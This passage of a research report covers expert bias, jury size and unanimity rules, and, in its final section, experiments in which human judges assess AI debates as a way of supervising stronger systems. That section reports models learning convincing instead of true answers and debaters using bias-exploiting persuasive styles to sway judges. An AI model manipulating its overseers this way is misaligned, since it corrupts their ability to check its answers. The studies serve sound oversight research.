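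Otzipka and Volbert's own experiment found weak evidence that the hiring side shifts an expert's opinion. They asked 159 German psychologists and psychology students to assess an ambiguous abuse case for the defense, the alleged victim's lawyer or the court. On a scale from 0 to 100, the average rating of the allegation's credibility was about 20 for the defense, 27 for the victim's lawyer and 28 for the court. The differences narrowly missed statistical significance (*p* = 0.06). Participants working for the defense picked out more evidence against the allegation than those working for the victim's lawyer, but this difference was barely significant (*p* = 0.047), and the sample was smaller than the 206 the researchers had planned.

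These experiments mostly used letters and small payments, so it is not surprising that their effects were weaker than in 2013. They suggest that allegiance is a common tendency that varies in size with the task and the pressure. It would be a mistake to apply the 0.85, which came from one tool and one file, to experts in general.

### Warnings and checklists

The easiest remedy to try is reminding experts that their duty is to the court. In Short's second experiment, participants who received this reminder with the defense's material were no less partisan than those who did not, but with 38 participants the experiment could have detected only a large improvement.

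More structured methods have not worked much better. Otzipka and Volbert had half their participants list the evidence in a grid, mark whether each item fitted each of three competing explanations, and prefer the explanation with the least evidence against it. The grid did not significantly change their ratings or the evidence they emphasized. One likely reason is that participants still chose which facts went into the grid. Sauerland and colleagues also found no benefit from asking people to consider alternative scenarios.

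### Court-appointed and joint experts

A court can appoint its own expert, or have the parties agree on a single expert whom they both instruct. Pepper, a judge of the Land and Environment Court in New South Wales, lists both among that court's responses to partisan testimony. Either arrangement removes the expert's reason to favor one side, and stops each lawyer from choosing the most favorable of several opinions.

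But neutral experts often disagree too. In serious criminal cases, Hawaii's courts order three independent evaluations of a defendant's mental state. The Jury Expert's *Forensic Mental Health Evaluations* (2013) reports how often all three evaluators agreed, and the last column is calculated from those figures.

| Question | All three agreed | Chance that the other two would outvote one expert picked at random |
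|---|---|---|
| Is the defendant fit to stand trial? | 71% | 10% |
| Was the defendant sane at the time of the crime? | 55% | 15% |
| Is the patient ready for release from the hospital? | 53% | 16% |

A court that appointed only one expert on sanity would therefore get the minority opinion in about one case in seven, without knowing it. Disagreement among evaluators was also associated with more returns to the hospital. Hawaii's courts released 43 of the patients in the study. Within three years, 34.5% of those whom all three evaluators had considered ready were back in the hospital, compared with 71.4% of those on whom the evaluators had split. The numbers are small, but a court with a single neutral expert would have missed this warning sign.

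The Italian judge who wrongly blamed the MMR vaccine for a boy's autism had relied on one court-appointed expert, whereas the panel of four that Judge Pointer appointed in the breast implant cases got the science right. Several neutral experts are better than one, but they cost more, take longer, and still have to be chosen fairly.

### Questioning experts together

In concurrent testimony, or "hot-tubbing", opposing experts testify side by side and can answer each other. The Civil Justice Council (2016), which reviewed its use in England, distinguishes it from "back-to-back" evidence, where the experts testify one after another on the same issue. Concurrent testimony is common in Australia, but not in front of juries, and American courts have little experience with it, according to the Civil Jury Project's *Back to Back Experts Fact Sheet* (2016).

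Supporters of having opposing experts testify together hope that facing a colleague will make them behave less like advocates. Perillo, Perillo and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Testing the waters* with clinicians and advanced doctoral students, who judged whether a defendant was criminally responsible. Some testified in the traditional way, while others wrote a joint report on where they agreed and disagreed before testifying together. The two formats produced nearly identical ratings. In both, prosecution experts considered the defendant much more responsible than defense experts did (*d* = 1.87), and the gap did not shrink as the case went on.

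The gap of 1.87 reflects participants' existing beliefs as well as any drift, because the researchers classified participants by which side they already favored. That makes the experiment more like real litigation, where lawyers and experts choose each other, but it means a format designed to reduce drift also had to overcome those beliefs. Only 48 participants reached the testimony stage, so the study could have missed a moderate benefit. It also measured the experts' opinions, not the judge's understanding, so concurrent testimony might still help a judge see exactly where two partisan experts disagree.

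### Experts who do not know who is paying

Blinding is the most direct remedy for drift. An intermediary chooses an expert, pays the fee and passes on the file without revealing which side asked for the opinion. If a false belief about the client shifted experts' scores in 2013, an expert with no belief about the client should not drift toward either side.

Christopher Robertson and David Yokum (2012) tested how jurors respond to blinded experts, who give their opinion without knowing which side requested it. Mock jurors watched a staged malpractice trial in which either one of the medical experts or neither was blinded. Jurors found the blinded experts more credible, and having one roughly doubled a side's odds of winning. A party with a strong case therefore has a reason to use a blinded expert even if no court requires it. But the experiment tested persuasion and did not show that blinded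 experts were more accurate.

Blinding also doesn't stop lawyers from choosing among experts. A lawyer who could secretly ask ten blinded experts and call only the most helpful one would produce the same bias as before, but the testimony would look more trustworthy. To correct for this, the expert would have to testify that the other nine had disagreed, or the lawyer would have to accept the first opinion. The files can also reveal which side hired the expert if a lawyer decides what goes into them.

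### What the adjudicator can and cannot correct

A more skilled adjudicator could correct some of these errors. An adjudicator who understands the Static-99R can notice when two experts agree on the score and differ only in the comparison group. Knowing about allegiance, an adjudicator can also look most closely at the items that require judgment, and give less weight to an expert found through a search that only the richer side could afford. Judges do not necessarily do this. Short describes a 2015 study in which 77% of 75 Canadian judges relied heavily on an expert's risk assessment, and only one disregarded it. Jurors do discount partisan experts, but perhaps unevenly. Pacific Standard mentions research suggesting that jurors in sexual predator cases doubt the defense's experts more than the state's.

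The 2013 experiment had no neutral group, so it cannot show how much of the three-point gap came from each side. Even if the right adjustment for each side were known, it would correct only the average score. Experts on the same side gave the same man scores more than 20 points apart, so moving every score by a point or two would leave most of the error.

Adjudicators cannot detect some other errors from the testimony alone. Suppose that 80% of qualified experts think a drug is harmless. A family whose lawyer consults ten of them at random has an 89% chance of finding at least one who thinks it is harmful, and the manufacturer, doing the same, will almost certainly find one who thinks it is harmless. If instead 80% think the drug is harmful, the chance that both sides find a witness is the same. Adjudicators therefore cannot tell which view is common in the field from the fact that two credentialed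 experts disagree. A judge with technical training may be able to work out which expert has the better argument, but a generalist judge who cannot do that is no better placed than a jury, however many experts the judge has seen.

Requiring both sides to disclose every expert they consulted would help far more. If 16 of the 20 thought the drug harmless, a lay jury could understand that as easily as a judge. But lawyers would respond by consulting fewer experts, or by approaching only those whose views they already knew from published work, so the court might do better to poll a random sample of experts itself.

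## Jury size, unanimity and deliberation

A jury can be more accurate than its individual members because their mistakes partly cancel out. Eleven people who are each right 60% of the time can, by majority vote, match a judge who is right 75% of the time, provided their mistakes are independent. Jurors hear the same witnesses, so their mistakes are not independent and the real gain is smaller. Larger juries and juries that must be unanimous deliberate more thoroughly, but there is little direct evidence that their verdicts are more accurate.

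### Condorcet's theorem

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published his jury theorem in 1785. Suppose an odd number of people vote on a question with two possible answers, each is right with the same probability *p*, and their errors are independent. If *p* is above one half, the majority is right more often than any single member, and its accuracy approaches 100% as the group grows. For a group of *n* people, the probability that the majority is right is

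*P* = Σ C(*n*, *k*) *p*ᵏ (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over every *k* greater than *n*/2,

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* people out of *n*.

With five jurors who are each right 60% of the time, exactly three are right in 34.6% of cases, four in 25.9% and all five in 7.8%. The majority is therefore right in 68% of cases. The same calculation for other groups gives:

| Each member right | Majority of 5 | Majority of 11 | Majority of 101 |
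|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 84% | 92% | over 99.9% |
| 60% | 68% | 75% | 98% |
| 40% | 32% | 25% | 2% |

When each member is less than 50% likely to be right, the group is less accurate than its members, and adding people lowers its accuracy further. If a technical question misleads most people, a large jury is therefore more likely than a small one to get it wrong.

The number of jurors needed to match a judge also rises quickly with the judge's skill. If each juror is right 60% of the time, it takes 11 jurors to match a judge who is right 75% of the time and 41 to match one who is right 90% of the time.

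### Mistakes that jurors share

A persuasive but mistaken expert can mislead many jurors at once. If the correlation between any two jurors' errors is *ρ*, the average of *n* votes is about as informative as the average of

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent votes. At a correlation of 0.3, eleven jurors are worth 11/4, or 2.75, independent ones. An unlimited number of jurors would be worth only 1/0.3, or about 3.3.

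How much shared mistakes affect the verdict depends on how they are distributed across cases. In a common model, a juror's chance of being right varies smoothly from case to case, following a beta distribution. If that chance averages 60% and the correlation between jurors' votes is 0.3, a majority vote of eleven jurors is right only 63% of the time, compared with 75% if they voted independently.

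The mistakes may instead be concentrated in a few cases. Suppose jurors are right 70% of the time in four trials out of five, but in the fifth a misleading expert reduces this to 20%. Each juror is still right 60% of the time overall. The majority of an eleven-person jury is right in 92% of the ordinary trials and 1% of the misleading ones, or 74% of all trials. Adding jurors cannot raise this above 80%, because a larger jury is even more likely to be wrong in the misleading trials.

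Nobody has measured how correlated real jurors' errors are, because that would require knowing the correct verdicts. But most mock jurors missed the same subtle flaws in research, so the correlation could be high in technical cases.

### Can unanimity convict the innocent?

American criminal juries must be unanimous to convict. In *Convicting the Innocent* (1998), Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer questioned whether this rule is sure to protect innocent defendants. They pointed out that if conviction requires every vote, a juror's vote changes the outcome only when all the others have voted guilty. A juror who privately leans toward innocence should therefore reason that, if his vote matters, eleven other people thought the defendant was guilty, so he is probably mistaken. But if every juror reasons this way, the guilty votes no longer show what the jurors privately thought.

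In their model, each juror has a private impression that is right with probability *p*. Jurors who lean toward guilt vote guilty, and those who lean toward innocence also vote guilty with some probability *s*. A juror then votes guilty with probability *g* = *p* + (1 − *p*)*s* if the defendant is guilty, and *i* = (1 − *p*) + *ps* if the defendant is innocent. If guilt and innocence are equally likely at the start, and a false conviction is *k* times as bad as a false acquittal, a doubtful juror is indifferent between the two votes when

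(*g*/*i*)ⁿ⁻¹ × (1 − *p*)/*p* = *k*.

Suppose *p* is 80%, *k* is 10 and the jury has 12 members. The equation gives an *s* of 57%, so more than half of the jurors who lean toward innocence vote guilty.

| Rule for convicting | Innocent defendants convicted | Guilty defendants acquitted |
|---|---|---|
| All 12 votes, everyone votes on their own impression | 4 in a billion | 93% |
| All 12 votes, strategic voting | 0.6% | 66% |
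| 7 of 12 votes | 0.4% | 2% |

When jurors vote strategically, unanimity produces more errors of both kinds than a simple majority does. Under the 7-vote rule in this example, jurors have no reason to vote against their own impressions. A larger jury does not help either, since a unanimous jury of six would convict 0.5% of innocent defendants, slightly fewer than the jury of twelve.

Peter Coughlan's *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (2000) replied that this model leaves out two important features of real juries, mistrials and deliberation. In the model, a single vote for acquittal acquits the defendant, but in most American courts it hangs the jury and the prosecutor can try again. A juror's vote can therefore also matter when the other eleven want to acquit, and a doubtful juror who votes guilty might block a correct acquittal. Jurors also talk before they vote. If they roughly agree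 on how certain they need to be to convict, they can share their impressions honestly and all vote for the verdict that the combined impressions support. Coughlan found that unanimity then does at least as well as other rules.

His second point is weaker when jurors disagree about reasonable doubt. A juror who demands near certainty may hide an impression that the defendant is guilty, to stop the others from convicting. David Austen-Smith and Feddersen argued in 2006 that unanimity makes such dishonesty more tempting, because one holdout can block the verdict.

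Serena Guarnaschelli, Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey tested the theory in *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (2000). Students voted in groups on which of two jars the experimenters had chosen, one representing guilt and the other innocence. Each student privately saw one ball, which indicated the right jar 70% of the time. When a "conviction" had to be unanimous and nobody could communicate, 36% of those who saw an "innocent" ball in groups of three voted guilty anyway, as did 48% in groups of six. The theory predicted 31% and 65%.

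So people did vote strategically, and more often in larger groups. But unanimity produced fewer false convictions than majority rule, contrary to what Feddersen and Pesendorfer had led people to expect. The gap between 48% and 65% helps explain this. At 65%, a group of six would convict an innocent defendant 19% of the time, but at 48% only 7% of the time, because one honest vote blocks a conviction. In other sessions the students took a practice vote first, and most of them used it to reveal what they had seen, which supports Coughlan's argument that communication reduces the problem.

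### Six jurors or twelve

In *Williams v. Florida* (1970), the Supreme Court allowed states to use six-person juries in criminal trials. It reasoned that a smaller jury was acceptable if it did the same job as a larger one, and it saw "no discernable difference" between their results. *Juries in flux*, by Parisi and Singh, reports that 28 states have reduced the size of their juries over the last 125 years.

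A 1997 meta-analysis by Michael Saks and Mollie Marti covered 17 studies and about 2,000 juries. Twelve-person juries deliberated longer than smaller juries, hung more often and were more likely to include members of minority groups. They may also have remembered the testimony more accurately. These differences are good reasons to expect better verdicts from larger juries, but they don't show whether the verdicts were more accurate.

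Calabresi, Diamond and colleagues (2026), in *Brief of Amici Curiae in Support of Petitioner*, add that larger juries raise more issues and argue more vigorously, while members of smaller juries share speaking time more evenly. The brief is advocacy, since it asks the Supreme Court to overrule *Williams*, and Saks and several other signatories did much of the research it cites. But its argument about representation is simple arithmetic. If 10% of the population belongs to a group, 72% of randomly chosen twelve-person juries will include at least one member of it, compared with 47% of six-person juries. In 277 civil trials in Cook County, Illinois, where Black people made up 25% of the jury pool, 2% of twelve-person juries and 28% of six-person juries had no Black members.

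The same arithmetic applies to technical knowledge. If one person in ten can recognize a confounded study, doubling the jury from six to twelve raises the chance of having such a person from 47% to 72%. This increase may matter more than the extra votes. If jurors vote independently and each is right 60% of the time, Condorcet's formula, with ties broken by a coin toss, predicts that the majority will be right 68% of the time with six jurors and 75% with twelve. If their votes have a correlation of 0.3, six jurors are equivalent to 2.4 independent jurors and twelve to about 2.8, so an experiment would need a very large sample to detect any difference between the verdicts of six-person and twelve-person juries.

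Jury size also affects whether a dissenter has an ally. In Solomon Asch's experiments in the 1950s, people conformed to the majority much less when even one other person agreed with them. These results suggest that one juror against five is in a weaker position than two against ten, although the *Williams* decision treated the two situations as much the same. If 20% of the public would favor acquittal in a case, at least two jurors will favor it on 73% of twelve-person juries, but on only 34% of six-person juries.

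The Supreme Court considered this kind of research in *Ballew v. Georgia* (1978) and ruled that five jurors were too few. The lead opinion cited evidence that smaller juries deliberate less effectively and may be less accurate. But most of the studies had compared juries of six and twelve, so they were better evidence against the six-person juries allowed by *Williams* than against juries of five. The Court still kept *Williams*. Smith and Saks (2008) conclude in *The Case for Overturning Williams* that American law now has no sound basis for setting a minimum size.

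Six states (Arizona, Connecticut, Florida, Indiana, Massachusetts and Utah) still hold some criminal trials with fewer than twelve jurors, and Florida does so in every case without a possible death sentence (Sherman, *Supreme Court will decide whether criminal cases must have 12 jurors*, 2026). That may soon end, because Hamed Kian, a Florida chiropractor whom a six-person jury convicted of practicing with a suspended license, has asked the Supreme Court to overrule *Williams*. The Court will hear the case on January 13, 2027 (U.S. Supreme Court, docket for *Hamed Kian, Petitioner v. Florida*, 2026). Justice Gorsuch called *Williams* "an embarrassing mistake" in a dissent when the Court declined to hear an earlier challenge (U.S. Supreme Court, 2024). Florida warns that a change could disrupt many cases, since about 5,000 convictions there are on direct appeal (State of Florida, *Brief in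 Opposition*, 2026).

The result may not depend on the research, because Kian's lawyers argue mainly that "jury" meant twelve people in 1791, when the states ratified the right to one.

### Majority verdicts

A court can also change how many jurors have to agree. Reid Hastie, Steven Penrod and Nancy Pennington tested this in *Inside the Jury* (1983). They showed a filmed murder trial to 69 mock juries of twelve from Massachusetts jury pools, and required 12, 10 or 8 votes for a verdict. The unanimous juries deliberated nearly twice as long as those that needed eight votes. Juries under the majority rules tended to vote earlier and to stop soon after reaching the required number, and jurors with minority views took less part in the discussion.

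Shari Diamond, Mary Rose and Beth Murphy saw something similar in real trials, using films of 50 civil jury deliberations in Arizona. The juries usually had eight members and needed six votes. In *Revisiting the Unanimity Requirement* (2006), they report that some majorities lost interest in the holdouts once they had enough votes, although the holdouts often had serious arguments about the evidence. These cases show how a majority rule can end a discussion before anyone has answered the minority's objections, though the study did not compare these juries with unanimous ones.

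The argument for majority verdicts is that unanimity produces hung juries, which take up time and may leave guilty people unpunished. The best voting rule also depends on the size of the jury. *Accuracy of Verdicts under Different Jury Sizes and Voting Rules* (Guerra, Luppi and Parisi, 2020) finds in a theoretical model that either a large jury with a majority rule or a small unanimous jury can maximize accuracy without producing too many hung juries. A small jury with a majority rule therefore looks like the worst combination, and the Supreme Court has required six-person criminal juries to be unanimous since 1979.

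In 1972, the U.S. Supreme Court allowed Oregon and Louisiana to convict defendants on non-unanimous votes of twelve-person juries. Hans and colleagues recount that justices on both sides cited Kalven and Zeisel's survey. Justice White relied on the researchers' claim that jurors who favor acquittal are about as likely to hang a jury as those who favor conviction. Justice Douglas replied that, in the survey, one to three jurors held out against conviction in 44 of every 100 hung juries and against acquittal in 12. Louisiana required only nine votes for a verdict, so under its rule these juries would produce 44 convictions and 12 acquittals. That would improve accuracy only if most of the 44 convicted defendants were guilty, which no one could tell from the survey.

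*Ramos v. Louisiana* (2020) required unanimity for serious crimes in every state. The Court relied mostly on what a jury trial meant when the states ratified the Constitution, and on the racist history of the rules allowing non-unanimous verdicts in Louisiana and Oregon, rather than on evidence about accuracy.

These criminal rulings do not apply to civil trials, which include most disputes over drugs and patents. Federal civil juries can have as few as six members, though they normally have to be unanimous. *Are Hung Juries A Problem?* (Hannaford-Agor, Hans and colleagues, 2002) reports that 34 states allowed non-unanimous civil verdicts by the late 1990s. Some of the hardest scientific questions can therefore go to juries with fewer safeguards than criminal juries have.

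### First ballots and dissenters

Kalven and Zeisel thought that deliberation hardly mattered, because the majority on the first ballot nearly always won. The National Center for State Courts' survey of criminal juries confirms that strong majorities usually win. Hans and colleagues report that 11 of 89 juries with a strong first majority for conviction went on to acquit, and 3 of 71 with a strong first majority for acquittal went on to convict. The difference between these reversal rates, 12% and 4%, could be due to chance.

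But jurors have often talked for some time before the first ballot. Only about two in ten jurors said their jury voted right at the start, while four in ten said it voted in the middle of deliberations or later. A lopsided first ballot may therefore already reflect persuasion. *A Jury of One*, by Waters and Hans, reports that 24% of jurors in the same survey said they had changed their minds during deliberations. When the first ballot was closely split, 80% of juries still reached a verdict.

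Some jurors who voted with the rest of their jury privately disagreed. The survey asked jurors what verdict they would have given as a "one-person jury". Depending on how Waters and Hans define the jury's verdict, between 38% and 54% of juries had at least one member who would have given a different one. These figures may overstate how many jurors felt pressured, because some may have answered with their opinion before deliberating, or with the verdict they would have given if they could ignore the law.

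Dissenters who favored acquittal were much more likely to hold out than those who favored conviction. Of the 167 jurors who would have acquitted when the majority wanted to convict, 35% held out and hung the jury, compared with 12.5% of the 184 who would have convicted when the majority wanted to acquit. This contradicts the claim that Justice White relied on in 1972, and suggests that unanimity protects defendants more than it helps prosecutors.

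The dissenters who gave in were less sure of their votes than those who held out, and found it harder to decide. The holdouts also thought they understood the expert testimony better, whether they favored conviction or acquittal. If they were right, requiring unanimity gives extra influence to the jurors who can best follow the experts. But these were the jurors' own ratings, and people confident enough to hold out may also overrate their understanding.

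### When deliberation corrects mistakes and when it spreads them

Deliberation works best when one person can show the others that an answer is right. Suppose only 10% of people can spot the flaw in a study, but anyone can see it once someone points it out. Twelve jurors who took a majority vote without discussion would almost never find the flaw. But 72% of juries would include at least one person who can spot it, and that person could explain it to the others during deliberation.

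Deliberation can correct many mistakes about testimony, because jurors can remind each other of what a witness said. In *Are Twelve Heads Better Than One?* (1989), Phoebe Ellsworth found that mock juries were good at correcting factual mistakes but poor at correcting misunderstandings of the law. A juror who is right about a legal definition may have no way to prove it to a more confident colleague who is wrong. The same could happen with statistics. In the Delaware DNA experiment, deliberation barely improved jurors' understanding of the biology.

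Talking can also destroy the independence that Condorcet's theorem requires. Suppose eleven jurors, each right 60% of the time, state their opinions aloud in turn. Each gives their own opinion until one side leads by two, and then everyone else joins that side. The group is right 69% of the time, compared with 75% if the jurors had written down their opinions first and taken a majority vote. If the first two speakers are wrong, the other nine join them without giving their own opinions.

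Jurors can preserve more of this information by voting secretly before they talk. In the National Center's data, dissenters were more likely than other jurors to have sat on juries that voted early and by secret ballot. Secrecy may make people more willing to dissent, or juries that already disagree may choose to vote secretly.

Deliberation can also push a group beyond what its members wanted. For *Deliberating about Dollars* (2000), David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Daniel Kahneman asked about 500 mock juries to set punitive damages. In 27% of the juries, the award was at least as high as the highest amount any member had wanted beforehand. Discussion could not correct the jurors' estimates because no fact could show the right amount, so the side arguing for more seems to have had an advantage.

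### When a group can replace a better judge

If errors are independent, each person's vote should have a weight proportional to the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*), where *p* is that person's probability of being right. If a juror who is right 60% of the time gets one vote, a judge who is right 75% of the time should get 2.7 votes, and one who is right 90% of the time should get 5.4. The 90% judge should therefore prevail if eleven of these jurors split 8 to 3 against the judge, but not if they split 9 to 2.

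A jury's combined vote is weaker evidence when the jurors' errors are correlated. If the jurors all believed the same mistaken expert, a 9–2 split is little better than one juror's opinion, and the judge's view should prevail unless the same expert misled the judge too. This limit also applies to human panels that judge AI debates.

A lay jury is a good substitute for a more skilled judge when each juror has a better than even chance of being right and the jurors tend to make different mistakes. Both conditions are plausible when jurors must decide whether a witness is lying or piece together a long series of events. A jury can also work for a technical question if at least one juror understands it and can explain it to the others. But if no juror can see why a study is misleading, adding more people like them will not help. A specialist judge who understands the study could be more accurate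 than any number of such jurors, and so could a jury with one trained member, provided the others listen.

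## Experiments with human judges of AI debates

A jury that cannot follow a misleading study is in much the same position as a person supervising an AI system that knows far more than they do. One proposed solution is AI debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers to a question and a judge picks one. In several experiments, people were more accurate after a debate than after advice from a single system, although in one they did hardly better than chance. What they believed about the topic beforehand could matter a great deal, but there is little sign that experience of debating helped. (The "judges" in these experiments are mostly ordinary people recruited online, not professionals.)

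*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) explains why Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate between AI systems in 2018. Developers usually train language models on people's ratings of their answers. If the raters cannot tell a true answer from a false one, the model learns to give convincing answers instead of true ones. In a debate, the judge can know much less than the systems, because each system gains by exposing the other's mistakes. Training systems to win debates should therefore make them more truthful, as long as it is harder to lie than to refute a lie.

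Unlike nearly all trials, these experiments use questions with a known right answer, so researchers can measure factual accuracy directly. They usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single system argues for one answer and the judge can question the system. The assigned answer is right half the time.

### Stories and COVID-19 claims

Michael and colleagues mainly used human debaters to stand in for future AI systems. They recruited 19 people, most from New York University's debate team, to debate and judge questions about science fiction stories. The debaters could read the story, but the judge saw only their arguments and short verified quotations from the story. Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies.

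When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters and consultants, judges were right 78% of the time with debate and 80% with consultancy, so debate had no advantage. Human consultants who argued for the wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time, compared with 13% for GPT-4, which left fewer mistakes for an opponent to correct. Michael and colleagues infer that debate should become more useful as AI systems get better at arguing. However, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a study by Joshua Engels and colleagues that tested oversight in four games. Debate did best for a given gap in ability, but every method worked less well as the supervised system grew stronger.

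In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) asked 68 judges whether specific claims about COVID-19 were true. Half the judges already held mainstream views about the disease and half held skeptical ones. The judges' accuracy rose from 63% to 70% across 448 debates between two copies of GPT-4o, and fell from 61% to 60% across 448 consultancies.

When judges started with the right answer and a single consultant argued against it, they kept the right answer only 49% of the time. In debates, judges switched from right answers to wrong ones much less often, whether they had started out confident or unsure.

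### What judges believed beforehand

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (October 2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues reported experiments with 507 participants. The researchers wrote 100 pairs of statements about ten scientific and technological topics. In one pair, the true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and the false one was that it funded research into such flights and then gave up. Each participant chose a statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again.

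Accuracy rose from 41% to 58% among the 92 people who read a debate and were then asked about the same statements. Among the 80 in the consultancy group, it fell from 51% to 49%. About a fifth of each group switched from the wrong answer to the right one, but only 4 people switched from right to wrong after a debate, compared with 18 after a consultancy. Consultancy also raised judges' average confidence from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale, although their accuracy did not improve.

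The improvement after debate is statistically significant, but the debate group happened to start with more mistakes to correct. The two groups' final accuracy differs by 9 percentage points, which could easily be due to chance in samples this small.

Carro and colleagues had also asked participants a more general question beforehand, such as whether anyone had ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft. The answers made a large difference, both for single judges and for majority votes by three:

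| Belief about the general topic | Right before the debate | Right after the debate |
|---|---|---|
| One judge, correct belief | 62% | 70% |
| One judge, mistaken belief | 20% | 44% |
| Three judges, most with the correct belief | 67% | 83% |
| Three judges, most with the mistaken belief | 19% | 42% |

Debate narrowed the gap between single judges from 42 points to 26, but those who started with the mistaken belief were still wrong more than half the time. In the COVID-19 experiment, the mainstream and skeptical judges finished at 71% and 69%. This is probably because the COVID-19 claims did not line up with either group's general views, as the two groups were about equally accurate at the start. Carro and colleagues, however, wrote their false statements to fit the mistaken belief. Prior knowledge therefore seems to matter most when it bears directly on the disputed question.

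The judges in this experiment also had to rely entirely on the debaters' statements, whereas the story debates included verified quotations. This may be one reason accuracy was so much lower. The economic models of trials also predict better verdicts when parties cannot lie about the facts they disclose. Carro and colleagues note that earlier debates without a hidden source text had mixed results too.

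Knowing the AI system's own answer may also bias a judge. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, told 192 people that a chatbot was right most of the time, and had them use it to answer questions about law, medicine and an invented language. Half of them first read AI-written arguments for both answers. Overall, those who read both sides were right 73% of the time and the others 69%, which was not a significant difference, while the AI alone scored 75%. People who had read both sides were more accurate in the minority of cases where the AI's own answer was wrong, which are the cases where supervision is needed, but that comparison was exploratory.

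### Panels of judges

Courts often use several adjudicators, and Carro and colleagues tested whether having several judges helps with AI debates. They sorted people who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three and counted each group's votes. The majority was right in 43% of groups before the debate and 62.5% after it. Weighting each vote by the judge's confidence raised the final figure to 65%, a difference of only two groups.

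Most of that improvement came from the debate, not the voting. Single judges were already right about 61% of the time after reading a debate. By Condorcet's formula, a majority of three independent judges with that accuracy would be right about 67% of the time. The observed accuracy of 62.5% has a margin of error of about 11 points, so the experiment cannot show whether shared mistakes canceled out the benefit of voting.

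Discussion did not improve accuracy in another condition, in which groups of two to four people talked in an online chat after reading the debate. Their accuracy was 63% before the chat and 62% after it, but their average confidence rose from 66 to 71. The chats lasted only 3 to 10 minutes, and participants were not allowed to look anything up, so a person who knew the right answer had no easy way to prove it. A real jury has more time and can go back over the evidence.

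Panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 were less accurate when they had to deliberate until they reached a consensus, scoring 44% instead of 49%. Panels of seven copies were no more accurate than panels of three in any format, as one would expect if the copies make the same mistakes. Discussion did help panels of seven judges drawn from several different models, raising their accuracy from 58% to 64%. These judges had also been given different personas, so the improvement may not come from using different models.

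### Persuasive style

Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested whether how a debater argues can change the verdict when the facts stay the same. They used four detective stories with known culprits. In each debate, one AI system accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. In most of the debates, one side used a style designed to exploit a known weakness in human judgment. Each of 369 participants judged one debate without reading the story.

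The persuasive styles moved verdicts by 8.6 percentage points toward the side that used them (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). None of the four styles tested had a statistically significant effect on its own. The average effect may be larger than an ordinary debater would achieve, because Liu and colleagues kept only rewritten debates that had changed the verdict of at least one AI judge. But a system trained to win might discover more effective styles. The two sides never used the same style in a debate, so the experiment cannot show whether the effects would cancel out.

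Overall, the judges were right only about 52% of the time, and they did no better in debates where neither side used a special style. The cases were hard because the innocent suspect was the one readers of the original story had most suspected. The judges gave no verdicts before the debates, so the experiment cannot show whether debating helped.

Judges were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Liu and colleagues interpret this as a large advantage for the first speaker. But each story always had the same speaking order, so the two stories in which the truthful side spoke first may have been easier to judge.

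### Are some judges reliably better than others?

In the 2023 story debates, half the judges were each right at least 90% of the time, and the best two were right in all 36 debates they judged between them. Luck, rather than stable skill, could explain much of this. If every judge decided ten debates with an 84% chance of being right in each, about half would score at least 90%.

The two perfect records are harder to attribute to chance. If eight equally skilled judges each decided 18 debates, the chance that two or more of them would make no mistakes is only about 4%. But some judges may have had easier questions or better debaters. Chance alone gives a score based on 18 debates a standard error of about 9 percentage points. Reducing this to 3 points would take about 150 debates per judge, almost as many as the whole experiment had.

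Some of the skill may also have come from practice. The judges learned the right answer after every debate, which real judges seldom do, and competed on a leaderboard. Some of their mistakes looked easy to avoid, since in a quarter of the wrong verdicts the judge had ended the debate after one round, before either side could answer the other.

Each participant in the 2026 experiments judged only one debate, so the results can be used to compare groups but not to measure individual skill. Liu and colleagues found no link between accuracy and experience of judging or taking part in debates. People very familiar with detective puzzles did worse than those with little familiarity (42% against 58%), but the difference was barely significant and was one of many comparisons. Participants who knew about the persuasive technique in their debate were as likely as other participants to side with the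 debater who used it. Those who correctly identified which side was using a persuasive style chose that side less often, but were no more accurate. Participants also reported their education, but the analysis of expertise did not include it.

General reasoning ability may help judges a little. In the chatbot experiment, Recchia and colleagues found that accuracy had a correlation of 0.25 with numeracy and 0.15 with scores on a test of formal logic. Neither score predicted accuracy once they controlled for other factors. But each person answered only four questions, which is too few to measure accuracy well, so the true link could be stronger. The study of mock jurors that estimated both ability and the correct verdicts found a clearer link.

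More confident judges are not consistently more accurate. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, judges who rated their confidence at 75 or more after the debate were right 74% of the time, compared with 61% of all judges. In the detective debates, the most confident judges were right less than half the time. Rahman and colleagues found that judges were overconfident after both debate and consultancy, especially when they were more than 80% sure. They were less overconfident after debate than after consultancy. A supervisor who acted only on confident verdicts would therefore make fewer mistakes on some questions but not on others.

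### Expert and lay judges

Hardly any research compares experts with lay people as judges of the same AI debates. The nearest evidence is a second study by Recchia and colleagues, which did not involve a debate. They had 106 freelancers check an AI system's answers to 48 questions about law, surgery and an invented language, with about 20 minutes of online research for each. People with legal or medical experience did not do significantly better. However, they analyzed all the questions together, which could have hidden a lawyer's advantage on the legal ones.

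The scores also showed little sign of other differences in skill. With 48 questions each, luck alone would give the scores of equally skilled people a standard deviation of about 6 points. The actual standard deviations were 6 points in one group and 4 in the other. Many participants probably just accepted the AI's answer, and anyone who always did so would have scored exactly 75%, because the AI was right 75% of the time.

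Researchers have mostly chosen judges who do not know the subject, to imitate a person supervising a system that knows more. For example, *NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem* describes two pilot experiments on debates about computer code in which none of the five judges could program. An expert who already knows the answer can ignore the debate, so a high score would be weak evidence of how well that expert judges arguments.

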